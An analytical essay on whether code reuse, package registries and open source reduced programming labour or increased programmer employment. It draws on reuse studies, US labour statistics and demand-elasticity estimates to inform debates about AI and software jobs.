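Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how likely a streak is to continue. If something has happened in all of n independent trials and we began with no idea how likely it was, the chance that it happens next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If we count Fortran, COBOL, packages and fourth-generation languages as four tools that didn't replace programmers, the chance that a fifth won't either is five in six.

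Even that is too generous, because the four trials weren't independent. Brooks reckoned that computer hardware had improved a millionfold for its price in 30 years, and cheap hardware created demand for software whichever tools programmers were using. If it carried the profession through all four, we have something closer to one trial, and the rule gives two in three. (Some failed forecasts also don't belong in the count. Ed Yourdon predicted massive unemployment among American programmers in his 1991 book, but *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, a look back in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes him blaming foreign competition and ruling out automation as the cause.)

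Looking only at programmers also introduces selection bias, because their occupation survived. Employment of keypunch operators, an occupation that has since disappeared, grew throughout the two decades before 1970 while computers improved enormously. An operator in 1970 could have argued from that experience that better machines meant more keypunching.

The record is good evidence against predicting job losses by working out how much labour a tool saves and subtracting that many jobs. For Fortran, with its fourfold saving, that prediction would have been badly wrong. The record is much weaker evidence about a tool that can do more of the job than its predecessors, and even Hu and colleagues accept that generative AI may be broader than any single earlier tool.

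## How far did libraries and package registries cut the cost of building software?

The argument from libraries depends on the premise that they reduce the labour each program takes. Nearly every programmer would agree, and the idea is older than any package registry. But few people have measured the reduction, and most of them did so before npm existed.

### From a parts catalogue to npm

At a NATO conference in October 1968, Douglas McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories complained that people starting on a compiler always asked which table mechanism to build, rather than which one to use. His paper *Mass Produced Software Components* (McIlroy, 1969) proposed an industry that would sell ready-made routines from a catalogue, as other firms sold screws and resistors. Customers would choose a routine by its precision, speed and robustness, and use it without looking inside. The sine function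 alone would come in about 300 versions, covering ten levels of precision, two number formats, five ranges of input and three degrees of error checking. The supplier would generate most of them automatically from a few models.

McIlroy expected a software components industry to save labour. Bell Labs had about 100 general-purpose computers from a dozen manufacturers, and its staff wrote much the same supporting software for each. The components factory would be staffed like a big software project, but "with the masses of coders removed". McIlroy thought public money might have to start the industry, but said he would call it a failure if it needed outside support for long.

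The catalogues that programmers eventually adopted offered code for free. CPAN, the Comprehensive Perl Archive Network, opened in 1995 as a collection of Perl code that volunteers copied to servers around the world. PyPI began in 2003 as little more than a list of Python packages, many of which were hosted on their authors' own websites, and the installer pip followed in 2008. Maven Central developed around Maven, a tool for building Java programs, which from 2005 also downloaded the dependencies of dependencies. npm launched in 2010 and soon became larger than the others.

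| Registry | Language | Opened | Approximate size in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPAN | Perl | 1995 | over 40,000 distributions |
| Maven Central | Java | early 2000s | 500,000 projects |
| PyPI | Python | 2003 | 400,000 packages |
| npm | JavaScript | 2010 | 2 million packages |

(The registries count slightly different things. One CPAN distribution often contains several modules, for example.)

Sites that host the source code of whole projects grew even faster. SourceForge had about 240,000 projects by 2010, according to an article republished by O'Reilly, a technology publisher. In 2020 GitHub had roughly 190 million repositories, many of them experiments that nobody else would ever use. Increment's *A call for change* (May 2019) put installations from npm at more than 18 billion a month. Most companies' build servers reinstall the same packages for each build, so that figure is a poor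 measure of how often programmers decided to reuse code.

### What a registry adds to a library

McIlroy's audience liked the idea but saw practical problems with it. D'Agapeyeff argued that small components weren't worth the trouble, because a programmer could write one in less time than it took to work out how to load somebody else's. Bemer said that no existing vocabulary described routines well enough for people to search for them. Gill wanted a "computerized conversational catalogue" instead of a printed one.

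Registries dealt with much of this. Each package has a searchable page, and one command installs it along with the other packages it depends on. Most registries also encourage a convention for version numbers. In version 8.3.0 of the date picker, the first number should change when an update might break programs that use it, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes bugs. Developers can therefore accept bug fixes automatically and put off riskier updates. Many package managers also write a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in a project, so that a colleague's laptop and the company's server run the same code.

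These conveniences matter most for small pieces of code. Reuse saves labour if writing the code would take longer than finding someone else's, fitting it in and looking after it. If a helper function takes an hour to write, a programmer will write it when finding and installing a library takes three hours, but will use the library when that takes ten minutes. Large libraries, such as databases, were worth using even when fetching them was inconvenient. Registries extended reuse to code that takes an afternoon to write, and eventually to code that takes five minutes. McIlroy had anticipated this too. He suggested sending components "by communication link", and thought that "even very small components might be profitably marketed".

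### The savings and the costs

When a hotel's developer installs a date picker package, she doesn't have to write a calendar, test it in twelve languages or document it for her colleagues. Other users find many of its bugs before she does, and its maintainers fix them. If the hotel hires another programmer, he may well know the package already.

But she also has to choose between dozens of calendars, learn how this one works and make it fit the page. *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse* (Mohagheghi and Conradi, 2007) reviewed eleven industrial studies from 1994 to 2005, two of which gave figures for the work of fitting in a component. At Hewlett-Packard, it took 19% as much work as writing the component from scratch. At an electronics firm, it took only 1–3% as much for components that programmers used without opening up the code.

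In the same two studies, Hewlett-Packard spent 11% more on a reusable component than on an ordinary one, and the electronics firm spent 1.6 to 2.5 times as much. Hewlett-Packard recovered its investment in the second year for one product and in the sixth for the other. A company that takes a package from npm avoids this expense because the package's developers have already done the extra work, often in their spare time.

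Modifying a component can destroy the benefit of reusing it. Two studies in the review, both of NASA software, found that heavily modified components were about as faulty as new ones, or took more effort to correct than any others.

Dependencies also create work later, because each one needs updates and any of them can fail. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew more than 250 packages from npm after the company that ran the registry gave the name of one of them to another firm. One of the packages was left-pad, eleven lines of JavaScript that add spaces or zeros to the start of a piece of text to bring it to a given length. Babel, a tool that many companies used to prepare their JavaScript for older browsers, depended on left-pad through another package, and developers around the world could no longer build their programs. Somebody published an identical replacement within minutes,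 but it had a new version number and many packages required the old one. npm restored the original after about two and a half hours and later restricted the removal of packages that others rely on.

A competent programmer could write left-pad in a few minutes, so a team that could not release its software that afternoon probably lost more time than the package had ever saved it. Most of the affected teams had never chosen left-pad or heard of it.

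The failure of event-stream in 2018 was more serious. Increment reports that programmers were downloading this package about two million times a week when its author, Dominic Tarr, who no longer used it, handed it to a volunteer. The volunteer made improvements to avoid suspicion, then added code to steal credentials from cryptocurrency apps. Developers discovered the malicious version within a month, and thousands had to remove it. Tarr wrote that he got nothing from maintaining the package. The companies using it had saved the cost of writing and maintaining it, but they had no say in who took over.

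Costs like these are hard to total. ITWeb, reporting the views of the business researcher Frank Nagle, says that the purchase price of software is less than 10% of the cost of setting up, using and maintaining it, and that some research finds free software 5% to 20% more expensive than paid software in the long run. Those figures cover software in general, including large systems that need support staff, so they don't carry over to a small component like a date picker. They do suggest that the zero price of free software is a poor guide to how much it saves.

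### What studies of reuse measured

The simplest way to measure the saving is to compare similar projects that reuse different amounts of code. Melo, Briand and Basili (1995) did this with a graduate class at the University of Maryland in *Measuring the Impact of Reuse on Quality and Productivity in Object-Oriented Systems*. They randomly assigned students to eight teams, which each spent four months building the same system for a video rental shop. Every team received libraries for windows and menus, text and files, and databases, plus a small one for customer records, and could use as much or as little of them as it liked.

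The researchers reported productivity in lines of code per hour, counting reused lines as output. Dividing each team's lines by this figure gives the hours it worked:

| Team | Code reused | Lines per hour | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 20 | 264 |
| 2 | 2% | 18 | 280 |
| 4 | 15% | 34 | 303 |
| 3 | 26% | 32 | 365 |
| 6 | 38% | 31 | 264 |
| 5 | 40% | 51 | 159 |
| 7 | 43% | 70 | 140 |
| 1 | 68% | 159 | 155 |

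Team 1 worked 41% fewer hours than team 8 on the same set of requirements. It produced eight times as many lines per hour, but that figure overstates the saving because team 1 delivered almost five times as many lines, mostly by including so much library code. The three teams that reused at least 40% of their code averaged 151 hours, 44% less than the 272 hours averaged by the two teams that reused almost nothing.

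The three teams in between averaged about 311 hours, longer than the average for the two that reused almost nothing. Melo and colleagues explain that team 3 had to learn how to build graphical interfaces and that team 6 built an unnecessarily elaborate one. Across all eight teams, the correlation between reuse and hours is about −0.65, which is not statistically significant with so few teams. The teams also chose how much to reuse, so the better programmers may have made more use of the libraries.

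The evidence on errors is stronger. Independent testers found two errors in the 25,388 lines that teams had reused unchanged, and 157 in the 25,642 lines they had written from scratch. Programmers spend much of their time finding and repairing errors, so libraries save labour partly by leaving fewer errors to fix.

*Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse* covers eleven studies, none of them a real experiment. Three reported significant gains in "apparent" productivity, the measure that made team 1 look so good. Results for "actual" productivity, which counts only new lines, were inconsistent. In one Italian company, a project that reused 25% of its code produced new lines no faster than a project without systematic reuse. But a team that writes at its usual speed and has 25% less to write still does about 25% less work, provided that the program would have been just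 as long without reuse.

If libraries supply a share s of a program, and using library code takes a fraction c of the labour needed to write it, total labour falls by s(1 − c). The two Hewlett-Packard products reused 68% and 31% of their code, and c was 0.19, so the formula predicts labour savings of 55% and 25%. A later paper that cites *An industrial study of reuse, quality, and productivity* (Frakes and Succi, 2001) gives the actual productivity gains as 57% and 40%, which means 36% and 29% less labour per line. The prediction is close for the second product but far too high for the first.

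A likely reason is that lines of code are a poor measure of work. Both NASA studies found that the modules programmers reused unchanged tended to be smaller than the rest. If programmers mostly reuse the easy parts, 68% of the lines may account for much less than 68% of the effort.

Frakes and Succi studied programmers who reused existing code as they needed it, without a company programme that required it. This is the kind of reuse closest to everyday use of a package registry. In four small sets of C and C++ modules from industry, more reuse generally went with better quality, but the results for productivity were mixed. An earlier controlled experiment at Virginia Tech, *An Empirical Study of the Object-Oriented Paradigm and Software Reuse* (1991), found that reuse raised productivity in both object-oriented and conventional languages.

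Later work produced more reports of benefits than measurements of them. For *What software reuse benefits have been transferred to the industry?* (2018), Barros-Justo, Pinciroli and colleagues searched 2,413 papers up to the end of 2016 and kept 49 that described benefits in industry. Of these, 25 mentioned higher productivity, but only 13 of the 49 discussed possible flaws in their methods. The researchers concluded that there was too little data to judge how far the benefits had reached industry. Companies are also less likely to publish accounts of failed reuse programmes.

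### What free software did for firms

A saving on one project doesn't necessarily make the whole company more productive. Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, looked for company-wide gains in data on more than 1,500 American companies from 2000 to 2009. He used each company's staff, capital and IT spending to estimate its expected value added (roughly, its sales minus what it buys from other companies), then tested whether companies with more free software produced more than expected.

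Using free open-source software raised firms' value added, but only if they already had what Nagle calls an ecosystem of complements, such as skilled IT staff. For these firms, a 1% increase in use raised value added by 0.002% to 0.008%. If that relationship held for large changes, a firm that doubled its use would raise its value added by 0.14% to 0.56%. *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods*, Nagle's summary of his results in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that companies that made IT products or used IT heavily benefited at once, while others gained nothing in the first year and only a little later.

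Nagle worked to separate causation from correlation, since well-run companies might be both more likely to adopt free software and more productive. An earlier draft, *Crowdsourced Digital Goods and Firm Productivity* (Nagle, 2016), shows how much this matters. It compared firms with one another and reported an effect of 0.093%, at least eleven times as large as the published one.

The study is weak evidence about libraries in either direction, because it measures the use of free operating systems such as Linux. A company can run Linux on every server and still write all its own code, or use many npm packages in programs that run on Windows. Value added also includes gains unrelated to programmers' time, such as lower licence fees. More usefully for the argument from libraries, the study found that firms needed skilled people to benefit from free software at all. Free software therefore at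 least partly complemented technical labour at those firms, although Nagle didn't measure whether they later hired more technical staff.

### The $8.8 trillion estimate

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School reached a much larger number in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), which estimates what it would cost to replace the open-source code that companies use. According to The Decoder, they used one dataset of open-source code in companies' products and another of code on those companies' websites. *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* explains that they counted the lines in each package, converted them into hours with COCOMO II, a standard formula for estimating programming effort, and then used wage figures to convert the hours into money.

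Writing all the widely used packages once more would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own copy, the bill would be $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. Companies would then spend 3.5 times more on software than they do, according to the researchers. (Adding $8.8 trillion to the $3.4 trillion the world spent on software in 2020 gives about 3.6 times current spending, so "3.5 times as much" would be closer.)

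The total depends heavily on a few packages. heise online's *Harvard study* reports that about 5% of developers account for 96% of the $8.8 trillion, and that code in a single language, Go, makes up more than $5 trillion of it. JavaScript, which has by far the largest registry, comes second with less than a quarter of Go's figure. The researchers also left out operating systems, which Nagle's earlier study had measured, so neither result can be used to check the other. In *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (2024), the programmer Chad Whitacre, then at the software company Sentry, calls the paper "fundamentally flawed" and notes that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the research.

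The $8.8 trillion does not show how many jobs open source destroyed or made unnecessary. At $100,000 for a year of a programmer's time, it would pay for 88 million years of work, but the figure assumes that every company would rebuild the same software whatever it cost. In the terms used earlier, that is a price elasticity of zero. The Jevons argument holds only if the elasticity is above 1, so nobody can consistently use the $8.8 trillion as a measure of labour saved and also argue that cheap software created the demand for programmers.

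Suppose that losing open source really did make software 3.5 times as expensive to build, and that programmers' pay were the only cost. How much companies would then spend on programmers depends on the elasticity:

| Price elasticity of demand | Software built | Spending on programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 3.5 times as much |
| 0.5 | −47% | +87% |
| 1 | −71% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | −85% | −47% |

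Only the first row matches the valuation. In the last row, open source has nearly doubled spending on programmers, even though it replaces a huge amount of work.

Companies could also cope without writing their own packages. A hotel with no free date picker would probably use the browser's plain one or ask visitors to type the date. If enough hotels wanted something better, a vendor would write one and sell it to all of them, which is the industry McIlroy had in mind. The total cost would then fall between that of writing each package once and that of writing it thousands of times, a range too wide to be much help in estimating how many programmers would have work.

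### How large a saving the evidence supports

The better figures suggest that projects able to use libraries heavily saved between a quarter and a little under half of their labour. The saving was about 25% for the Italian project, 29% and 36% for the Hewlett-Packard products, and 44% for the Maryland teams. Savings on a single component can be much larger, up to 81% in one study in Mohagheghi and Conradi's review, but they apply to only part of a project. Casual reuse can save nothing. Frakes and Succi found no consistent gain, and the three Maryland teams that reused between 15% and 38% of their code saved no time on average.

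None of these studies assigned reuse at random, and most involved a handful of projects. The larger ones covered code that companies had written for themselves, and Mohagheghi and Conradi listed the reuse of open-source components as a gap for future research. The studies also predate npm. A web application today may consist mostly of code from a registry, and a small team could not write its own browser interface, encryption and database. For such a team the saving is probably well over half, though today's developers also spend time on updates and security alerts that the Maryland students didn't face.

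Whether jobs increase or decrease depends on the elasticity of demand, so a better estimate of the saving would not settle the argument about jobs. A 40% saving means that each programmer produces 67% more. If buyers get the whole benefit, employment rises by 29% when the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 23% when it is 0.5. If the saving is 75%, each programmer produces four times as much, and employment doubles at the higher elasticity and halves at the lower one.

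## How did the number of programmers change as reuse spread, and what else was driving it?

Between 1970 and 2014, the number of Americans in computer jobs grew about tenfold, and it has grown further since. Reusable code spread over the same decades, which is consistent with libraries having created programming jobs. But most of the extra workers arrived before package registries had many users.

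### Tenfold growth in computer jobs

The US Census Bureau first listed computer work as a separate set of occupations in 1970, when most computers were large machines in government offices, laboratories and factories. Beckhusen (2016), in *Occupations in Information Technology*, follows the number of information technology (IT) workers from then on:

| Year | IT workers | Share of labour force | Growth per year since the previous row |
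|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% | – |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% | 3.6% |

The number of IT workers grew fastest in the 1990s and slowest in the decade after the technology bubble burst. In 2014, about three in five did something other than programming, such as running networks or staffing a help desk. Software developers made up 25% of IT workers, programmers 9.9% and web developers 4.3%.

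Another set of estimates, in Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006), goes back to 1950. It shows the number of mathematicians and information technologists rising from 18,000 in 1960 to 157,000 in 1970, 784,000 in 1990 and 1.88 million in 2000. The group grew almost ninefold in the 1960s and roughly two-and-a-half-fold in both the 1980s and the 1990s. It is narrower than Beckhusen's group and leaves out programmers, who are counted with technicians in a category that shrank from 800,000 to 700,000 during the 1990s. By either count, computer work had been growing quickly for decades when CPAN, the archive of Perl code, opened in 1995.

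Long series like these are hard to build because the occupational categories keep changing. The Census Bureau had three IT categories in 1970 (programmers, systems analysts and everyone else), two in 1980, eight in 2000 and twelve in 2010. "Computer software engineers" first appeared as a category after the 1990s boom, according to the Census Bureau's *The Increasing Complexity of IT Occupations*.

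To compare years, Beckhusen converts the older job categories into the 2010 ones using Census Bureau conversion rates. Her figure for network architects in 2000, for example, is 26% of the old category of network systems and data communications analysts plus 2% of the computer scientists and systems analysts. Errors in these rates affect the total number of computer workers less than the number in any one occupation, because most errors only move people between computer jobs.

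### Where the programmers went

Official statistics distinguish programmers from software developers. A developer works out what a program should do and designs it, while a programmer writes code from the developer's specifications. Many people do both, and their job title often depends on fashion.

Fortune (2025), citing the Washington Post, reported that the US had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980. The number rose from more than 300,000 in 1980 to over 700,000 at the peak of the dot-com boom, then fell to about half that peak by 2025. Total US employment grew by nearly 75% over the same 45 years.

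The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* tables, which come from a survey of households, make it possible to check how much of this decline is a change of title. They cover full-time employees, with software developers listed separately up to 2019:

| Year | Programmers | Software developers | Both | All computer and mathematical workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 | 1,396,000 | 3,051,000 |
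| 2003 | 492,000 | 701,000 | 1,193,000 | 2,790,000 |
| 2007 | 485,000 | 872,000 | 1,357,000 | 3,117,000 |
| 2010 | 429,000 | 973,000 | 1,402,000 | 3,202,000 |
| 2015 | 450,000 | 1,287,000 | 1,737,000 | 4,009,000 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 | 2,139,000 | 4,947,000 |

Adding developers and programmers together cancels out any movement between the two occupations. The number of developers grew by 142% from 2000 to 2019, but the combined total grew by only 53%. All of that combined growth came after 2010, since the total was almost the same in 2010 as in 2000.

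If every programming job that disappeared over the 19 years became a developer job, retitling would account for 264,000 of the 1,007,000 developers added, or 26%. The true share is probably much lower, because 197,000 of those programming jobs disappeared between 2000 and 2003, when the number of developers also fell slightly. The number of full-time computer scientists and systems analysts fell by another 154,000 in those three years. Employers were cutting jobs across the field, so *How many programmers are there?*, which attributes the decline after 2000 to recategorisation, is at best right about the slower decline that followed. After 2003, retitled programmers can explain no more than 7% of the growth in developers.

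The number of computer and mathematical workers grew by 54% between 2010 and 2019, about as much as the number of developers and programmers, so the growth of the 2010s did not come from people changing jobs or titles within that group. The combined count of developers and programmers may even leave out some software work, because the catch-all category "computer occupations, all other" grew from 282,000 to 627,000 between 2011 and 2017.

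Employer surveys count fewer programmers than the household survey does. In May 2017 they found 247,690, when the household survey had 423,000 working full time. By May 2025 the gap had widened, with 92,230 programmers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and 352,000 in the household survey. This is probably because people describe their own jobs in the household survey, and someone who answers "programmer" may be a software developer in the company's records.

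Employer and household surveys both show a large rise in the number of developers. Employers reported 677,900 software engineers in the *May 2003 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, 1,534,790 software developers in May 2022 and 1,687,890 in May 2025. The household survey, which includes self-employed and part-time workers, showed 758,000 software engineers and 563,000 programmers in 2003, and 2,077,000 developers and 334,000 programmers in 2024, an 83% increase for the two occupations together. The second of the three claims, that employers paid more people to make software, is therefore true of the United States, although the increase is much smaller than the growth in developers alone suggests.

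### What Bessen's figures imply about demand

Bessen connects this growth in jobs to productivity, which he measures as US software output per software developer, adjusted for price changes. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year between 2003 and 2022. Total output grew more than twice as fast, by about 9.3% a year, over the longer period from 2003 to 2025.

Official figures on business investment in software match his figure for output growth. The software line of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index* rose by 9.3% a year from 2003 to 2025, and by 9.5% a year from 2003 to 2022. Using the 9.5% figure, so that both rates cover the same years, gives growth of about 5.4% a year in the number of developers.

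In the earlier formula, output varies as A^(te), where A is output per developer, e is the price elasticity of demand and t is the fraction of a productivity gain that reaches buyers as a lower price. If lower prices caused all of the growth, dividing these logarithmic growth rates, output by productivity, gives a te of about 2.4. At that value, a 10% gain in productivity would raise output by about 26% and employment by about 14%.

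But 2.4 is an upper bound on te, because people also bought more software for reasons unrelated to its price. Let z again be the yearly growth in demand that would have happened at constant prices. The larger z is, the less of the growth in output is left for lower prices to explain:

| z, per year | te | Effect of productivity gains on developer jobs, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | +5.4% |
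| 2% | 1.8 | +3.3% |
| 4% | 1.3 | +1.3% |
| 6% | 0.8 | −0.6% |
| 8% | 0.4 | −2.5% |

The number of developers grows by 5.4% a year in every row. If new devices, new uses and higher incomes alone would have raised demand by more than about 5.4% a year, better tools slowed job growth. Bessen may well be right that demand is elastic, but his figures also fit the last two rows.

His count also appears to cover only software developers, because his growth rates match the official numbers for that occupation but not those for developers and programmers combined. Leaving out programmers makes employment appear to grow faster and productivity more slowly. From 2003 to 2019, output per full-time developer rose by 2.9% a year, while output per full-time developer or programmer rose by 4.9% a year. The upper bound on te is 3.0 when only developers are counted and 1.8 when programmers are included. The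 count that includes programmers is the better guide because both groups write software.

Bessen doesn't say how much of the productivity growth came from libraries, but the savings in the reuse studies allow a rough comparison. Growth of 3.9% a year for 19 years slightly more than doubles output per developer. A 40% saving in labour would raise output by 67%, which is most of that growth. A 75% saving would quadruple it, which is far more than the industry achieved with all its new tools combined. If web developers do save that much, either much of the saving came before 2003, or it is confined to part of the industry, or the official statistics miss some of it.

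### Why the price index matters

Statisticians can't observe the quantity of software directly, so they estimate it by dividing what companies spend on software by a price index. An index that falls faster gives higher estimates of output and productivity.

The software line of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* fell by 1.9% a year between 2003 and 2022. It combines different kinds of software, whose prices followed very different paths. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, the price of packaged software fell by 3.3% a year, while the price of software that companies write for themselves fell by only 1.0%. Here is the same calculation, with the same spending and the same number of developers, using each index in turn:

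| Price index | Price | Output | Output per developer | Upper bound on te |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house software | −1.0% | +8.4% | +2.9% | 2.8 |
| All software | −1.9% | +9.5% | +3.9% | 2.4 |
| Packaged software | −3.3% | +11.1% | +5.4% | 2.0 |

(The first three columns of figures are yearly changes.)

The difference between the indexes was larger in earlier years. From 1990 to 2010, the price of packaged software fell by 69% and that of in-house software by 4%. Programmers in both settings had much the same languages, libraries and computers, so it is hard to believe that their productivity grew at such different rates. In-house software has no selling price, so statisticians have to estimate one from other information. If they missed most of the improvement in in-house software, true productivity growth was faster than Bessen's 3.9% and the upper bound on te was lower.

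However, the upper bound is above 1 whichever index is used, because it equals output growth divided by the difference between output growth and employment growth. That ratio is greater than 1 whenever employment grows, but more slowly than output. The calculation would therefore show elastic demand for any occupation that had grown while becoming more productive, even if none of the new jobs had come from the gain in productivity.

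Prices offer a second way to estimate e. If general prices rose by a little over 2% a year, software became about 4% a year cheaper relative to other things. Output growth of 9.5% then implies that e is slightly above 2. This estimate has the same weakness, because it attributes the whole rise in demand to the lower price.

### Did anything change after registries spread?

If package registries created jobs by making programmers more productive, productivity should have grown faster as registries spread, and hiring should have picked up afterward. Reuse through registries has no single starting date, but it was much more common in the 2010s, after npm launched, than in the 1990s.

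| Growth per year | 1990–2000 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 15.9% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| Software prices | −2.3% | −2.0% | −1.8% |
| Output per hour at software publishers | 15.3% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| Full-time developers and programmers | – | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Output per developer or programmer | – | 5.8% | 4.8% |

Hiring sped up after 2010, but productivity growth did not. Compared with the previous decade, output per developer or programmer grew a little more slowly, and software prices fell at about the same rate. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Information*, which covers software publishers, output per hour grew fastest in the 1990s, when registries were new or did not exist. Between 2017 and 2022, when these companies did most of their hiring, their employment rose by 68% but their output per hour barely changed.

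This counts against the simple version of the argument, in which libraries created jobs by making software cheaper. The decade from 2000 to 2010 fits it especially poorly, because productivity grew by 5.8% a year while the number of developers and programmers stayed the same, which gives an elasticity (te) of 1.0. In the 2010s productivity grew more slowly but employment rose sharply, which gives a te of 2.0. Bessen's theory predicts that the elasticity falls as a product gets cheaper, so it is unlikely to have doubled. More probably, demand from other sources was weak in the first decade, which included two recessions, and strong in the second.

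The test has weaknesses. Productivity growth might have slowed even more without npm, since the large gains of the 1990s may have come from one-off improvements. The measure for software publishers counts the hours of sales and support staff as well as programmers, and measured output depends on how many customers buy each program. The price indexes also differ on when prices fell faster. In-house software prices fell 0.5% a year in the 2000s and 1.1% a year in the 2010s, while packaged software prices fell 4.3% a year and then 3.0%. Based on the in-house index alone, one could argue that registries did make software cheaper and that the official total hides it.

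### Other reasons to hire programmers

**Cheaper hardware** is the oldest rival explanation. Americans bought about 40,000 personal computers in 1976, over a million in 1980 and nearly 20 million in 1990, according to figures Beckhusen cites. The share of households with a computer rose from 8.2% in 1984 to 85% in 2014, though the later figure includes tablets and handheld devices. She attributes the growth in IT work to this spread of computers but doesn't test that explanation against others. Its timing does fit the 1970s and 1980s, when there were no public registries. Yearly computer sales rose almost twentyfold in the 1980s while the number of IT workers only doubled, which fits Brooks's account of small-computer owners buying packaged programs.

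The **web** is a better explanation for the boom of the late 1990s. Companies wanted websites and online shops, and investors funded thousands of new firms that promised to build them. Software output grew by 21% a year from 1995 to 2000. When the bubble burst, growth fell to 2% a year, and by 2003 employers had cut the number of full-time developers and programmers by 15%. Free code was at least as plentiful in 2003 as in 2000. Investors' confidence affected employment much more than libraries did in those years.

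Smartphones and cloud computing arrived shortly before programmer hiring sped up again. Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006, so new companies no longer had to buy servers. Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and opened its App Store a year later. About a third of American adults had a smartphone in 2011 and about four in five by 2019, and many businesses that already had a website now wanted an app as well. The number of full-time developers grew by 76% between 2010 and 2019. But npm, a package registry for JavaScript, launched in 2010, so the timing of the growth is as much evidence for the effect of registries as for that of smartphones.

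Borrowing was also cheap for much of this period. The US Federal Reserve held its main interest rate close to zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, and again from March 2020 to March 2022. Low rates particularly help software companies, which pay programmers now for products that may not earn anything for years. Employment at software publishers rose by 27% between 2020 and 2022, while their output per hour rose by only 3%. The pandemic probably also contributed by moving a lot of shopping and office work online. But low rates can't explain all the growth, because the number of full-time developers grew by 12% in 2018, one of the fastest years of growth, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates.

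Hiring also depended on the supply of programmers, and **immigration** provided many of them. In 1999, IT workers accounted for 59% of the planned H-1B visas, which let employers bring in skilled foreigners for up to six years. In 2014, about 430,000 of the 1.1 million software developers in the US (39%) were born abroad, compared with 17% of all workers. If immigrants had made up only 17% of developers and the number born in the US had been the same, there would have been nearly 300,000 fewer developers. That probably overstates the effect of immigration, because employers would have trained or attracted more Americans.

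Pay data suggests that the supply of programmers roughly kept up with demand. Average pay rose from about $77,000 for software engineers in May 2003 to $132,930 for software developers in May 2022. That is an increase of 2.9% a year, only slightly faster than consumer prices. If fewer people had been able to do the work, the extra demand would have raised salaries more and created fewer jobs.

**Offshoring**, by contrast, lowers the US count when a company moves work to India, even if the number of programmers worldwide stays the same or grows. Some of the US programming jobs that disappeared after 2000 may have moved abroad. Libraries could also have created jobs in other countries, which American surveys would not count.

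### Did libraries make the other causes possible?

But several of these causes arguably relied on open source. Much of the early web ran on Apache, which is free web server software. Android phones and most cloud servers run on Linux, and many phone apps needed free libraries. If the web needed free software to grow, open source should get some of the credit for the jobs the web created.

The reply is persuasive, but it supports open source in general better than it supports libraries, because it is easy to imagine a world with Apache and Linux but no npm. Package registries also depended in turn on the web, since volunteers could not have shared millions of packages without it and cheap storage. By the same reasoning, one could credit the web with whatever jobs npm created.

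When two causes strengthen each other's effect, there is no correct way to divide the resulting jobs between them. Suppose an economy would have 100 programming jobs with neither smartphones nor libraries, 120 with smartphones alone, 110 with libraries alone and 200 with both. Without libraries there would be 80 fewer jobs, and without smartphones there would be 90 fewer. It is therefore correct to say that 80 jobs depended on libraries and that 90 depended on smartphones, even though the two together added only 100.

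In this example, the 10 jobs that libraries add without smartphones are the more useful figure for the comparison with AI. If cheaper programming and a new device together created the jobs of the 2010s, AI that makes programming cheaper could add far fewer jobs unless something as useful as the smartphone arrives with it.

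## Did open source itself put more people in work?

To separate the effect of open-source software from other changes in the same years, economists look for an event that gave some people or firms more of it than others, then compare the groups. In 2012, for example, the French prime minister told government departments to favour open source, and in 2015 Google made the library it used for machine learning open source. Researchers have found effects on work in both cases, but they haven't shown convincingly that the total number of jobs rose.

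### How free software could create jobs

The simplest way for open source to create jobs is by making it cheaper to start a company. Suppose a new firm has $500,000 for its first year and would have spent $100,000 of it on a database and server software. If it uses free alternatives, it can hire another programmer with that money. Free software also lets some founders start companies they couldn't otherwise have afforded. But part of the $100,000 would have paid programmers at the database company, so the overall gain in jobs is smaller than the gain at start-ups.

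Free software also leaves customers with more money for services. Somebody still has to install the system, adapt it to the customer's business and keep it running, and the consulting firms that do this work would rather the budget went to them than to a software vendor. If they pass on some of the saving, they also win customers who couldn't afford a system before. *The Economics of Technology Sharing* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) describes such firms as "living symbiotically" with open source and gives the example of IBM, which reportedly spent more than $1 billion on open-source projects in 2001.

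Open source may also help people get into the profession. A beginner can read and change professional code without working for the company that wrote it. Lerner and Tirole, who first made this argument in 2002, think public projects also show a programmer's ability better than most paid work does, because outsiders can see who wrote each part, how hard the problem was and whether the solution worked. They cite a study of 147 contributors to Apache, the free web server. Contributors who reached a high rank in the Apache organisation earned 14% to 29% more, though the number of contributions made little difference to pay.

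Higher pay for well-known contributors doesn't mean more jobs. If a company has one vacancy and two applicants, it may choose the one with the better public record, but it hires one person either way. The record adds a job only if the company would otherwise have left the post empty for fear of choosing badly. Free code can also weaken a programmer's bargaining position, because an employer can replace someone more easily when many outsiders know the same software.

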